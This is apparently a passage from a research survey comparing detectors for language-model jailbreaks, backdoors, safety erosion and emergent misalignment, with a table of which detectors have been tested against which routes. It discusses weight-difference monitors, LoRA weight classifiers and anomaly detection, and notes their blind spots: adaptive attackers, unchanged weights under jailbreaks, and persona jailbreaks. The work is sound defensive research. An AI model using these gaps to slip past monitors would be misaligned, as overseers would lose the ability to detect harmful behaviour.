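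Attacks also change while the model stays the same. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and tested it on later ones. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. Retraining the detector weekly on its own labels, with no new human ones, lowered the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This works only while new attacks resemble old ones. Their detector takes text as input, but an activation probe trained once on a fixed set of attacks has the same weakness. An attacker who can adapt to a probe can often evade it, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little to reduce such attacks.

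### Detectors that don't need a common state

If the routes share no early state, a detector can instead look for differences between a model and its earlier version, or for any unusual processing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that most detectors require the target behaviour to be known in advance and usually need labelled examples of it. In principle, neither alternative has these requirements.

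Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and split each difference into ranked directions:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u with the largest σ are the directions along which fine-tuning most changed a layer's output. The monitor follows the top 20 from each layer's attention module and the top 20 from its MLP block. It records the range of cosines between these directions and the activations on ordinary traffic, and flags a request if any token's cosine falls outside that range.

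This monitor learns what is normal as it runs. If n requests are alike, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low on a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 requests. In the tests, the actual false-alarm rate stayed below 1%, and the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered answers in nine backdoor set-ups.

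All nine backdoors unlocked harmful answers, so these results don't cover triggers for other behaviour. The method also needs the original model. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so there is no difference for the monitor to use. Emergent misalignment changes the weights but may affect so many answers that the altered activations become part of the monitor's normal range.

Checking the weights alone could happen even earlier, before anyone runs the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in a LoRA adapter. A classifier trained on labelled adapters used these 20 numbers to separate poisoned adapters from clean ones with 100% accuracy in three model families. But the classifier needs backdoored adapters to train on, and it could miss a kind of poisoning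 that wasn't among them.

Without such training, weights are hard to read. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of each weight change. The model found none of 48 backdoored adapters this way. When it read a comparison of the models' outputs instead, it found 41 and wrongly flagged one of 48 clean adapters. It did identify 40 of 47 other backdoored updates from their weights. One likely reason it missed the first 48 is that those adapters changed only attention weights, so one of the summary's main tables, on the MLP blocks, was empty. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety erosion, testing whether the shape of an adapter's weights reveals what it was trained for and whether the model will comply with harmful requests.

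Anomaly detection assumes even less. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) explains that it makes no assumption about how the odd behaviour arises, whereas backdoor detection usually assumes a rare word or pattern in the input. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) needs only the model and a small set of trusted examples. It makes many slightly altered copies of the weights and measures each copy's loss on the trusted examples and on the suspect answer. If the answer depends on the same weights as normal behaviour, the losses should rise and fall together across the copies.

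Suppose three altered copies give a trusted example losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. An ordinary answer with losses of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 has a correlation of 1 with that example. An answer with losses of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0, which suggests that the answer depends on different weights. The detector averages these correlations over the trusted set and flags answers with low scores. It is based on the theory that a well-hidden backdoor has to use weights that barely affect normal behaviour, since ordinary testing would otherwise reveal it.

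The method reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on several kinds of language-model backdoor, including ones designed to evade detectors based on activations. It has to rerun the model with each set of altered weights, so it takes far more compute than a probe. It also measures how unusual a request looks, not whether it is harmful, so it could flag an odd but harmless request and miss a persona jailbreak that uses the model's ordinary ability to play characters. Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors of unusual activations could similarly miss backdoors planted in pretraining if those backdoors work through the model's normal mechanisms.

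### Which detectors have faced which routes

In the table below, "tested" means researchers measured detection on that route and compared it with harmless cases or clean models. "Partly tested" means they measured something closely related. Text classifiers should work on every route, but studies of backdoors, safety erosion and emergent misalignment mostly use them to decide which answers count as harmful, which doesn't measure their false-alarm rate.

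For safety erosion, the best evidence on prompt activations comes from Cao and colleagues, whose original harm probes still separated harmful from harmless requests in 138 fine-tuned models. For emergent misalignment, one study found that prompt activations roughly predict where a model will misbehave, and another, by Weckauff and colleagues, found that probes on answers transferred between six models. Neither study set a working threshold. The weight measures in *An Emergent Mirage* were unreliable.

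| Route | Text classifier on the answer | Activations on the prompt | Activations during the answer | Weight comparison | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | Tested | Tested | Tested | Untested | Untested |
| Backdoor | Partly tested | Tested | Untested | Tested | Tested |
| Safety erosion | Partly tested | Tested | Untested | Partly tested | Untested |
| Emergent misalignment | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Untested |
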